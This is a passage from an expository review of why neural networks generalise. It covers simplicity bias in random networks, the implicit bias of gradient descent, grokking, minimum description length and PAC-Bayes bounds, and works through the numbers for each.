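The balance is sensitive to the exponent. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, a random setting would be about 1,000 times more likely to compute a function of complexity 120 than one of complexity 20.

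### Changing the preference but not the size

Mingard and colleagues point out that nobody in the earlier studies had been able to change the preference for simplicity very much, so some other property of the networks could have explained their good generalisation. They changed this preference by using tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and again computed functions of seven binary digits.

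The method is to increase σ_w, which sets the spread of the random initial weights. When σ_w is small, similar inputs stay similar through the layers, but when it is large, each layer magnifies small differences until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, which researchers call the chaotic regime. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 moved the network into this regime without changing its design or its number of weights. The same change has almost no effect on a ReLU network's preference for simple functions.

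The preference for simple functions was weaker at σ_w = 8, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. Random settings mostly computed complex functions because there are so many more of them.

The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. The σ_w = 8 network generalised significantly worse than the σ_w = 1 network on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The σ_w = 1 network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network usually learned one more complex. In one experiment with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, all the σ_w = 8 network's solutions had a complexity of about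 70 or more, and all the σ_w = 1 network's solutions had a complexity of about 70 or less.

This is strong evidence that scarce storage does not explain why these networks behave simply. Each function takes at most 128 bits to write down, and both versions had the same set of more than 10,000 weights to store it in. A limit on bits per decision cannot explain the difference either, because a binary output never needs more than one bit.

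Mingard and colleagues also imposed a complexity limit by discarding every function above it. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the networks typically could not fit the training data. Raising it above that level had little effect on the error of the σ_w = 1 network, but the error of the random learner rose steadily. A strong preference for simplicity can therefore have nearly the same effect as a limit set at the right level, so we cannot tell from simple behaviour alone which of the two is responsible.

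Larger initial weights also change where gradient descent starts, which could itself affect the result. To separate the two effects, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training without gradient descent. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. They multiplied this probability by the prior to predict how complex the learned function would be. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both values of σ_w, so in this small system gradient descent behaved much like random sampling among the settings that fit the examples.

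Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR10 showed a similar pattern, with error on new images rising as σ_w or the number of layers increased. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the digit labels reduced the advantage of the networks with the stronger preference for simple functions. These networks are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is less direct.

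### Preferences that come from the design

The tanh experiment suggests that the preference for simplicity depends on particular design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of these choices. They gave networks random weights, computed the outputs on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the outputs by their frequencies, the order of the polynomials that describe them, and how well they compress.

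ReLU networks computed simple functions whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply with larger weights or more layers. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of transformers do, increased complexity. Transformers combine components that raise complexity with others that lower it, and those with random weights still produced sequences of low complexity.

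Adding units to each layer let a network represent more functions but did not change how complex its functions were when the weights were random. This fits the inductive-bias explanation, under which the added capacity should stay largely unused.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs. Gradient descent alone therefore does not make every kind of network generalise well.

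A preference for simple functions can also be a disadvantage. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each dataset. An activation function, such as ReLU, turns a unit's summed input into its output. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on data held back from training. Each round started from new random weights so that the activation function they found would also work in later training runs.

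For image classification, the search barely improved on ReLUs. When it started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GELU, a smoothed version already in wide use. The results were different when networks were trained on the same images to output the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, instead of choosing among ten classes. The best activation functions were then irregular, and trained networks that computed more complex functions tended to be more accurate.

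On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify by applying a series of tests to individual columns. Learned activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar pictures usually have the same label. But the best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLUs were already close to the best choice for some. Researchers developed modern networks largely on image tasks, so ReLUs may suit images partly because researchers kept the designs that worked well on them.

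### Why should a simple function be right?

If a preference for simplicity helps on some tasks and hurts on others, simplicity alone cannot explain good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues develop this into a philosophical objection. The classical theorems about generalisation require a sufficiently restricted class of functions, but their guarantee is just as strong for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions.

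Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for explanations based on the prior, which attribute simplicity to individual functions. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" hides a substantial assumption, that simple functions are more likely to be right. They consider several defences of it: the world may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, or the assumption may hold only in particular fields. They endorse none of these and consider the first too sweeping to explain much.

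The closest existing results are PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error of a learner in terms of its prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this one:

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

P(U) is the probability that a network with random weights gives the right label for all m training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a learner that samples from the functions that fit these examples, each in proportion to its prior probability.

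They applied it to networks trained on 10,000 images, after merging the ten classes into two. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. That bound corresponds to a P(U) of roughly 10^(−620), whereas P(U) would be about 10^(−3,010) if all labellings were equally likely. On CIFAR10, the bound was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%, so the bound was barely better than guessing between two classes. P(U) also fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more of the labels.

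These bounds connect the prior to generalisation. But Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this kind are tight only when the data suit the prior, and the bounds do not explain why real data should suit it.

### A theorem about randomly drawn networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result that starts from the target instead. Their learner draws the weights of a large ReLU network uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Any preference it has for simple functions comes from the network's design. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but it separates the effect of the design from that of the training method.

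Suppose the large network has width W and depth D, and a small network of width w and depth d can compute the target. With n training examples, the error of the randomly drawn network is then, with high probability, at most about

wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights. By this rough count, the number of examples needed depends much more on the size of the small network than the total number of weights would suggest.

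The proof compares two volumes of weight space:

- The settings that copy the small network have to place about wWD weights in narrow windows. If each window covers a fraction 1/q of the allowed range, these settings take up at least about q^(−wWD) of the whole space.
- A setting that is wrong on more than a fraction t of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−tn). On average, the bad settings that survive the training data therefore take up at most e^(−tn) of the space.

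The second volume is much smaller than the first once tn is well above wWD ln q, so a setting drawn at random from those that fit will almost certainly have an error below about wWD ln q / n. The factor d in the main formula comes from ln q. Small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network generally needs narrower windows.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The small network matches the target to within half the chosen precision on every possible input, using weights from the same range as the large network.
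- The large network is wider than the small one and at least as deep.
- The training examples are independent, have correct labels and come from the same distribution as the new inputs.
- An output counts as wrong if it differs from the target by more than the chosen precision.

The constants and logarithms matter considerably. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a precision of 0.01, the theorem allows ln q to be as large as about 72. The 300,000 in the example then becomes about 7 million, before including a further constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. That is close to the number of weights, so at this size the theorem may guarantee little for an overparameterised network. The advantage is clearer at greater widths, because the bound grows in proportion to W while the number of weights grows as W². At W = 10,000, the corresponding figures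 are about 70 million for the bound and 900 million for the number of weights.

Madhow and Wang build on a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, which covered weights restricted to a finite set of values. They extend it to continuous weights and to some targets that no ReLU network can match exactly, such as a sharp boundary between two regions. They also allow wrong labels, which the learner must fit too, but the guarantee is then much weaker. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is about Wε, again leaving out constants and logarithms. In a network of width 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand is enough to make the bound useless.

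The theorem answers part of the philosophical objection by proving that a target with a short description leads to good generalisation, even when the learner does not look for short descriptions. It also removes some of the freedom in choosing a description language, because it measures simplicity by the size of a ReLU network. But it assumes that a small network can express the target, and Sterkenburg and colleagues could ask why that should be true of real tasks. A small network generally cannot reproduce random labels, for example, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee for them.

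The theorem shows that the randomly drawn network agrees with the target on most inputs, but the network could still behave in a complicated way on the rest, so the theorem does not show that it computes a simple function. The bound also gets worse as W increases, so it limits how much extra width can harm generalisation but does not show that wider networks generalise better. Madhow and Wang cite work by Peleg and Hein in which greater width helped networks trained by gradient descent but not randomly drawn ones, which suggests that the training method itself contributes to generalisation.

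## The view that gradient training finds simple functions first

If a network were drawn at random from those that fit the data, any preference for simplicity would come from its design. But networks are trained by gradient descent, which starts at one setting of the weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error, so it reaches some settings that fit the data much more easily than others. Many researchers think this selection explains much of the simplicity of trained networks. They call it implicit bias or implicit regularisation because, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, networks often generalise well even without an added regulariser.

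### One equation with many solutions

The smallest case has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The solutions include (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). All of them have zero error, so the data do not determine which one training reaches.

Let the error be ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its slope is always twice as steep in w₂ as in w₁, so gradient descent changes w₂ by two units for every unit of w₁. Starting from (0, 0), it moves in a straight line to (1, 2) and stops. This is the solution closest to the start, and because the start is (0, 0), it also has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Its squared weights add up to 5, compared with 6.25 for (0, 2.5) and 25 for (5, 0), which are also solutions. Starting from (3, 0), gradient descent would end at (3.4, 0.8), the solution closest to that point.

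Now write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and let gradient descent adjust u₁ and u₂. The data are the same, and (1, 2) is still a solution, with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = √2. But the slope for each u is now proportional to u itself, so weights near zero change very slowly. If the steps are very small, the logarithms of the weights grow at these rates:

ln w₁: 4(5 − w₁ − 2w₂)

ln w₂: 8(5 − w₁ − 2w₂)

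The second rate is always twice the first. Suppose both weights start at 0.0001. By the time w₁ has grown by a factor of 100, to 0.01, w₂ has grown by a factor of 10,000, to 1. Training ends near (0.016, 2.492), and smaller starting weights bring the result closer to (0, 2.5). This solution is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are at or near zero. Its norm is larger than that of (1, 2), but the sum of its weights is smaller, at 2.5 instead of 3, so which solution is simpler depends on the measure.

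The size of the starting values can also determine which of the two results occurs. Suppose each weight is a difference of two squares, u² − v², and every u and v starts at the same value α. Both weights then start at zero, whatever the value of α.

| Starting value α | Solution reached |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

All four runs start with the same function and fit the same data with zero error. They learn different functions because α changes how easily each weight can move. These models are called diagonal linear networks, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) studies them.

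### Large margins and low rank

Researchers have proved similar results for larger models. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarises the early ones: gradient descent favours small weights when it minimises squared error, large margins when it minimises the logistic loss, and low rank in linear networks.

A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. If a straight line can separate two classes, many slightly different lines can too. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such data converges to the line with the largest margin. The logistic loss, the usual error measure for classifiers, approaches zero as the classifier's outputs grow but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing even after every example is correct. As they grow, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate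 the slope of the loss. If one example has an output of 10 in favour of the right class and another has 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the slope. Further training therefore acts almost entirely to move the boundary away from the nearest examples.

The low-rank results concern tables of numbers with missing entries, such as film ratings. In a table of rank one, every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. A rank-one table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but 2,000 numbers describe it fully. Tables of higher rank are sums of several rank-one tables. If a model stores the table as a product of two matrices and both start near zero, the strongest pattern grows fastest, as w₂ did above. Gradient descent then tends to fill in the missing entries with a table of low rank, even when the matrices are large enough to produce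 any table.

Each of these results applies to a particular combination of model, loss and training method. Madhow and Wang point out that networks generalise well with many losses and training methods, so a proof about one combination may explain less than it seems to. This is one of their reasons for studying randomly drawn networks.

### Learning in stages

Gradient descent can also favour simple functions by learning them earlier. Suppose two squared weights have separate targets, 1 for the first and 2 for the second, and both start at 0.0001. When the second weight has reached 90% of its target, the first has reached only 4% of its own. Ordinary weights starting from zero would both reach 90% at the same time. The squared weights therefore learn in two stages, moving first close to (0, 2) and then to (1, 2).

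The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) are saddles, where the slope of the error is zero but the error can still fall in some direction. Training slows down near each saddle and then speeds up as the next weight grows. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. If training stops at an intermediate stage, or if the simpler function already fits the data, the network has learned that simpler function.

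Recent theory extends this idea to networks closer to those used in practice. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) identifies a low-rank bias in the first escape from a saddle, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also covers deep nonlinear networks. A 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham uses saddle-to-saddle dynamics to explain a simplicity bias across several architectures.

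Experiments on ordinary networks show a similar order. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier can account for most of what a network learns early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise, and other researchers found that networks learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones.

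Learning simple patterns first can also be harmful. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with two features, either of which was enough to separate the classes. The first needed only one threshold, while the second needed several because its classes lay in alternating bands. The networks relied on the first feature even when it gave the smaller margin. *Wormhole Dynamics* notes that this bias can reduce accuracy on difficult or noisy tasks. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), transformers have such a strong simplicity bias that researchers can construct noisy datasets they fail to learn.

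Networks do not always learn the functions with the shortest rules first. In a sparse parity task, the answer depends on whether an odd number of 1s appears in k particular positions out of n. The rule is short, but *Sometimes less is more* describes experiments in which the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. The error stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, although the network had been making gradual progress that the error did not show.

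### How long the starting point matters

In the two-weight example, the solution depended on where training began. If this were also true of practical networks, the preference for simplicity in a network with random weights could survive training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by varying the size of the initial weights.

They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR10, with initial weights at 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples, with several newer methods, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They ran each combination of settings ten times, with 300 passes through the data in each run.

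| Training method | Difference in test accuracy between the best and worst initial scales |
|---|---|
| SGD with small steps | 26.5 points |
| The same SGD with stronger weight decay and steps ten times as large | 0.3 points |
| Adam with small steps | 4.3 points |
| Standard SGD recipe | 0.0 points |

These figures are for batches of 128 images. With small-step SGD, the networks classified over 99.5% of the training images correctly at every scale of initial weights, but their test accuracy fell from 85% at the smallest scale to 59% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes hardly changed the difference. The highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%, came from the standard recipe, which uses large steps, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), weight decay and altered copies of the images.

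Das and colleagues explain the difference with a model that computes abx from an input x and two weights a and b. If the steps are extremely small, gradient descent leaves a² − b² unchanged. When trained to fit ab = 1, a model that starts with a and b equal and close to zero ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (3, 0) ends near (3.02, 0.33). Both compute the same function, but in a larger network such differences can affect the answers to new inputs. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² towards zero, and larger steps or noise from small batches also change it. The number of passes through the data is therefore a poor measure of how much training has removed the effect of the starting weights. For weight decay, a better measure is its strength multiplied by the sum of all the step sizes. In their experiments, a value of 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points, and a value of 4.7 reduced it to less than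 1 point.

They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training rather than from the network's state before training. This weakens one part of the architectural explanation. Mingard and colleagues had shown that large initial weights can lead to complex functions, but this study shows that a good training recipe can remove that effect.

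The experiment does not show how much the network's design contributes, because every run in the main comparison used the same one. The design determines what function each setting of the weights computes, no matter how thoroughly training erases the starting values. The study also covered only one kind of image network and one dataset.

### Random guessing against gradient descent

Comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data is a direct way to separate the two explanations. The equation gives a small example. If a learner picks u₁ and u₂ at random from all the pairs that satisfy u₁² + 2u₂² = 5 to within a tiny error, it gets a w₁ below 0.1 only about 9% of the time. Gradient descent from small enough starting values always gets w₁ below 0.1. Both learners have the same design, so the strong preference for the sparse solution must come from gradient descent.

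In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared SGD on real networks with two methods that use no gradients. One, guess-and-check, draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly, and the other is a search method. With few training examples, both reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. The researchers concluded that good generalisation does not depend on gradient descent.

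Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near-tie between SGD and random networks to the initial weights used for SGD. They trained 2,000 small networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues used, networks trained with SGD scored 83.6% and random networks scored 82.8%. With standard initial weights, networks trained with SGD scored 96.3%.

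Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change which class these networks choose, so the scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check. It does affect SGD, because large initial weights produce large outputs. Once the network gets every example right, large outputs make the loss almost zero and its slope so small that training effectively stops while the boundary is still close to the examples. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to continue training random networks that already fitted the data, and nearly all of them improved.

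Peleg and Hein then made the networks wider or deeper. Greater width improved the results of SGD but had little effect on random networks, and it did not change how likely random weights were to fit the data. SGD also found larger margins in wider networks. Greater depth made random networks worse, while the results of SGD either worsened or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least with so few training examples.

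The narrowest network had enough capacity to generalise well, since it did so when trained on 400 examples instead of at most 32. SGD did not find a good solution from the smaller training set. Greater width therefore helped in this case by changing which solution SGD reached.

Theory supports part of this view. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a 2025 study of matrix factorisation, proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as width increases and that gradient descent does better. But it proves that guess-and-check improves with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found in image networks. The effect of depth therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

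The evidence from guess-and-check is limited to very small training sets. A learner with no preference would label 32 examples from two classes correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Networks can have better odds, but the number of attempts needed still rises steeply with each new example.

### Estimating how many networks generalise

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit with methods from molecular simulation. They treated the weights like particle positions and the training loss like energy, then estimated the entropy (the logarithm of the volume of weight space) for each combination of training loss and test performance. In four tasks, typical networks with a low training loss generally performed at least as well as networks trained with SGD, which supports the volume hypothesis.

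This advantage was smaller in wider networks, and in one task it disappeared at a width of 1,000. That fits Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits from width. Some of the networks were very small, and one experiment on MNIST used only 250 images and 362 weights.

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the results disagreed because the amount of training data differed. They tested this with networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. Their base network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks, too many to list. Guessing is also impractical, because a learner with no preference would get 600 labels from ten classes all right about once in 10^600 attempts.

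Physicists developed a method for such cases, which estimates the density of states, meaning how many arrangements of a system share a given property. Here, the arrangements are networks, and the method groups them by the number of training examples they get right and by their test accuracy. It then makes a long random walk through the networks:

- Each step proposes changing the sign of a few weights, usually between three and nine.
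- The walk always accepts a move to a group that it estimates to be smaller or the same size. It accepts a move to a larger group only some of the time, and less often the larger that group seems to be. If the group seems ten times as large, for example, it accepts one such move in ten.
- After each step, it increases its estimate of the size of the group it is in, which makes further visits to that group less likely.

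Once the walk visits all the groups about equally often, the estimates give the groups' relative sizes. The method then repeats the process with smaller adjustments to make the estimates more precise. Among the networks that get every training example right, a randomly chosen one is most likely to have the test accuracy of the largest group.

The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent for the base network. The last column is the random networks' error rate divided by that of gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a similar dataset of small pictures of clothing.

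| Dataset | Training examples | Random fitting networks | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

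Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data increases, and that its bias matters most when data are scarce. For the base network, the accuracy gap in percentage points supports this, but some of the narrowing is unavoidable as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage shrank by both measures.

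The table also shows that the design matters a great deal. A learner with no preference would score about 10% on new images, however many training examples it fitted. The random networks reached 75.0% on MNIST with 600 examples, and gradient descent added 13.5 points. With 30 examples, gradient descent added more to the score than the design did.

The disagreement may depend more on the number of training examples per weight than on dataset size alone. The MNIST experiment by Yang and colleagues used fewer images than the largest training set here, but it had about two images for every three weights, while Pakman and colleagues had at most one for every 127. Pakman and colleagues also tested a network about twice as large. Its random versions, unlike those of Peleg and Hein, were usually slightly more accurate than the smaller network's, but the larger size did not consistently widen or narrow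 the gap between random and gradient-trained networks.

All these experiments are far smaller than practical training. Pakman and colleagues used no more than 600 examples, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR10, and their longest run took 645 hours. Binary weights also require a special version of gradient descent. The gap on MNIST fell from 27.4 to 6.7 points when each step used a mini-batch instead of the whole training set, so the estimated contribution of gradient descent depends on which version researchers use. The results show that both the design and the training method matter in small networks, but not how much each contributes in a language model.

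### When memorising becomes faster than generalising

Sometimes a network gets all its training examples right long before it does well on new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Grokking seems to offer a simple test of the capacity explanation. If small networks learn general rules because they have no room to memorise, the delay should appear once networks are large enough to memorise their training sets.

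In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye tested this with small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number p, where numbers wrap around at p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained each network on half of all the divisions and tested it on the other half.

With p = 113, the training set has 6,328 divisions, and memorising the answers without using the rule takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimated from random-label experiments that their networks could store 0.785 bits per weight, so a network would need about 55,000 weights to memorise the answers. For several primes, the smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer weights than this estimate. Those networks may have learned the rule because they lacked the capacity to memorise the answers.

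Somewhat larger networks also generalised without delay, even though they had enough capacity to memorise the answers. This counts against limited capacity as the whole explanation. Memorisation consistently came first only in still larger networks.

To explain where the delay begins, Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data networks of each size needed to generalise on modular division, and how many they needed to memorise a random-label dataset with the same information content. Smaller networks generalised faster than they memorised. Both times fell as the networks grew, but memorising time fell more steeply, so beyond a certain size, memorising was faster.

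The delay began close to this crossing, typically in networks with about 32% fewer weights. Across ten primes, the order of the crossings almost perfectly matched the order in which the delays began. Taking the crossing into account also improved predictions based only on the storage that memorising requires.

Network size still matters in this account, because it affects how fast a network memorises. Song and Ye found that the time to memorise random labels depended mainly on the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels filled. According to their fitted curve, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A network with enough capacity to memorise can therefore still find the general rule first, because memorising is slow when it uses much of that capacity. Adding capacity speeds up memorising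 and can lead the network to memorise before it finds the rule.

They also predicted from their measurements that for primes above about 168, memorising would not be fast enough to cause a consistent delay at any network size. This was only roughly right, because consistent delays became rarer but still appeared in five cases at larger primes, the last at 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

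These results also limit the claim that gradient descent finds simple functions first. The largest networks first memorised a long table and only later learned the short rule for division. The order depends on how quickly gradient descent can learn each function, and it can change with network size even when the data and the rule stay the same.

The evidence comes from two-layer transformers and modular arithmetic. The distance between the crossing and the start of the delay changed with the training settings. The measured time to generalise may include some memorising, because a model can do both in the same run. Tests of initial weight size and of depth were inconclusive.

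Learning speed alone does not explain why a network that already gets every training example right goes on to learn the general rule. Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network first develops a memorising mechanism, which is quick to learn but needs large weights. A mechanism that implements the rule develops more slowly but can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. In their account, weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network from memorising to using the rule, however much capacity it has left.

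## The view that a preference for simplicity is itself an information budget

Weight decay is mathematically the same whether we call it a preference for small weights or a penalty on large ones. Some researchers make a similar point about simplicity. A preference among functions determines how many bits it takes to select each one, so a learner that prefers simple functions is also limiting how much information it uses. On this view, limited capacity and a built-in preference for simplicity describe the same trade-off, in which a more complicated function must fit the data enough better to justify its extra bits. This resembles the trade-off between reward and policy complexity, but here the bits describe a whole function instead of a single decision.

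### From probabilities to bits

The argument starts from a standard result in information theory. The most efficient code for a set of possibilities gives shorter codewords to likelier ones, with k bits for a possibility of probability 2^(−k). Selecting a function therefore takes k bits if the learner gives that function a prior probability of 2^(−k).

In the sixteen-state example, a learner with no preference gives all 12,870 tables the same probability, so each one takes about 13.7 bits to encode. If another learner gives the first-digit rule a probability of 1/8 and divides the rest equally among the other tables, that rule takes only 3 bits and every other table takes about 0.2 bits more than before. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, a learner can reduce the number of bits needed for some functions only by increasing it for others.

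### The two-part code

Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a principle for choosing between models, called minimum description length. The best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total length as

J(p, D) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x)

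D is a training set of N examples, each with an input x and a label y. The model p gives the correct label a probability of p(y|x), and L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The sum over all the examples is the number of bits needed to record the labels for someone who already has the inputs and the model. A label takes no bits if the model gave it a probability of one, and one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half.

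Suppose objects fall into two equally common classes. Colour indicates the right class 75% of the time, and shape always does. Without a model, each label takes one bit to record. A rule based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.81 bits per label to record, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits to describe and leaves none.

| Examples | No model | Colour rule | Shape rule | Shortest |
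|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 131 bits | 2,000 bits | no model |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 861 bits | 2,000 bits | colour rule |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 8,163 bits | 2,000 bits | shape rule |

The colour rule starts to save more bits than it takes to describe at about 265 examples, and the shape rule gives a larger net saving than the colour rule from about 2,400. The length of a rule's description is fixed, but the number of bits the rule saves grows with every example. A learner that follows this principle will therefore choose more complex functions as it gets more data, even if its capacity stays the same.

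### Bits in place of capacity

A short description of the training data does not by itself guarantee good answers on new inputs. PAC-Bayes bounds provide the missing link. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper, give a simple bound for a function f that fits every training example:

error ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

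The error is the fraction of new inputs that f gets wrong, m is the number of training examples, and P(f) is the prior probability of f, which the researcher must fix before seeing the data. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the examples are independent and come from the same source as the new inputs.

The proof starts from the fact that a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). It allows a total failure probability of δ and divides it among the functions in proportion to their priors, so f receives δP(f). Setting e^(−εm) equal to δP(f) and solving for ε gives the bound. A function with a low prior receives a small share of δ, so it takes more examples to reach the same guarantee.

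With 10,000 examples, a function that costs 100 bits and 99% confidence, the calculation is as follows:

- ln(1/P(f)) = 100 × ln 2 = 69.3
- ln(1/δ) = ln 100 = 4.6
- error ≤ (69.3 + 4.6) / 10,000 = 0.0074, or about 0.7%

A network with a million weights can store about 3.6 million bits, at 3.6 bits per weight. If that capacity replaces the 100 bits, the bound on the error rate becomes about 250, or 25,000%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Lowering it to 0.7% would take about 340 million examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls below 100% only for functions that take fewer than about 14,400 bits to encode.

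The choice of code can make this difference even when the network and the function stay the same. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) compares two codes for a set of weights. The first writes out every weight, so a million weights of 16 bits each always take 16 million bits. The second gives the number of non-zero weights, then the position and value of each one. A function with ten non-zero weights takes about 380 bits in the second code, which gives an error bound of 2.7% in the example above.

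The full PAC-Bayes bound covers learners that choose at random among many functions and make some training errors. McAllester's version is

L(Q) ≤ [1 / (1 − 1/(2λ))] × [L̂(Q) + (λL_max / N) (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))]

P is the prior distribution over functions, and Q is the learned distribution, from which the learner draws a function. L̂(Q) is the average loss on the N training examples, and L(Q) is the average loss on new ones. The loss on each example lies between 0 and L_max. The number λ must be greater than 1/2 and fixed in advance, and 1 − δ is again the confidence.

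KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence from the prior P to the learned distribution Q, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If Q always selects the same function f, the divergence equals ln(1/P(f)), the information needed to specify f under the prior. It is lower if the learner can accept any of several functions. Suppose 2^20 functions (about a million) each have a prior probability of 2^(−100), and Q selects each of them equally often. The divergence is then 80 bits, compared with 100 bits if Q always selected the same one.

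*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) explains that the classical bound for a finite set of functions includes the logarithm of the set's size. This is the number of bits needed to pick out any function in the set, so it measures capacity. PAC-Bayes replaces it with the KL divergence, which measures how many bits the learner has actually used. This replacement is the strongest mathematical argument for treating a preference for simplicity as a budget.

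McAllester also derives the learned distribution that makes the bound as low as possible:

Q(h) ∝ P(h) exp[−N L̂(h) / (λL_max)]

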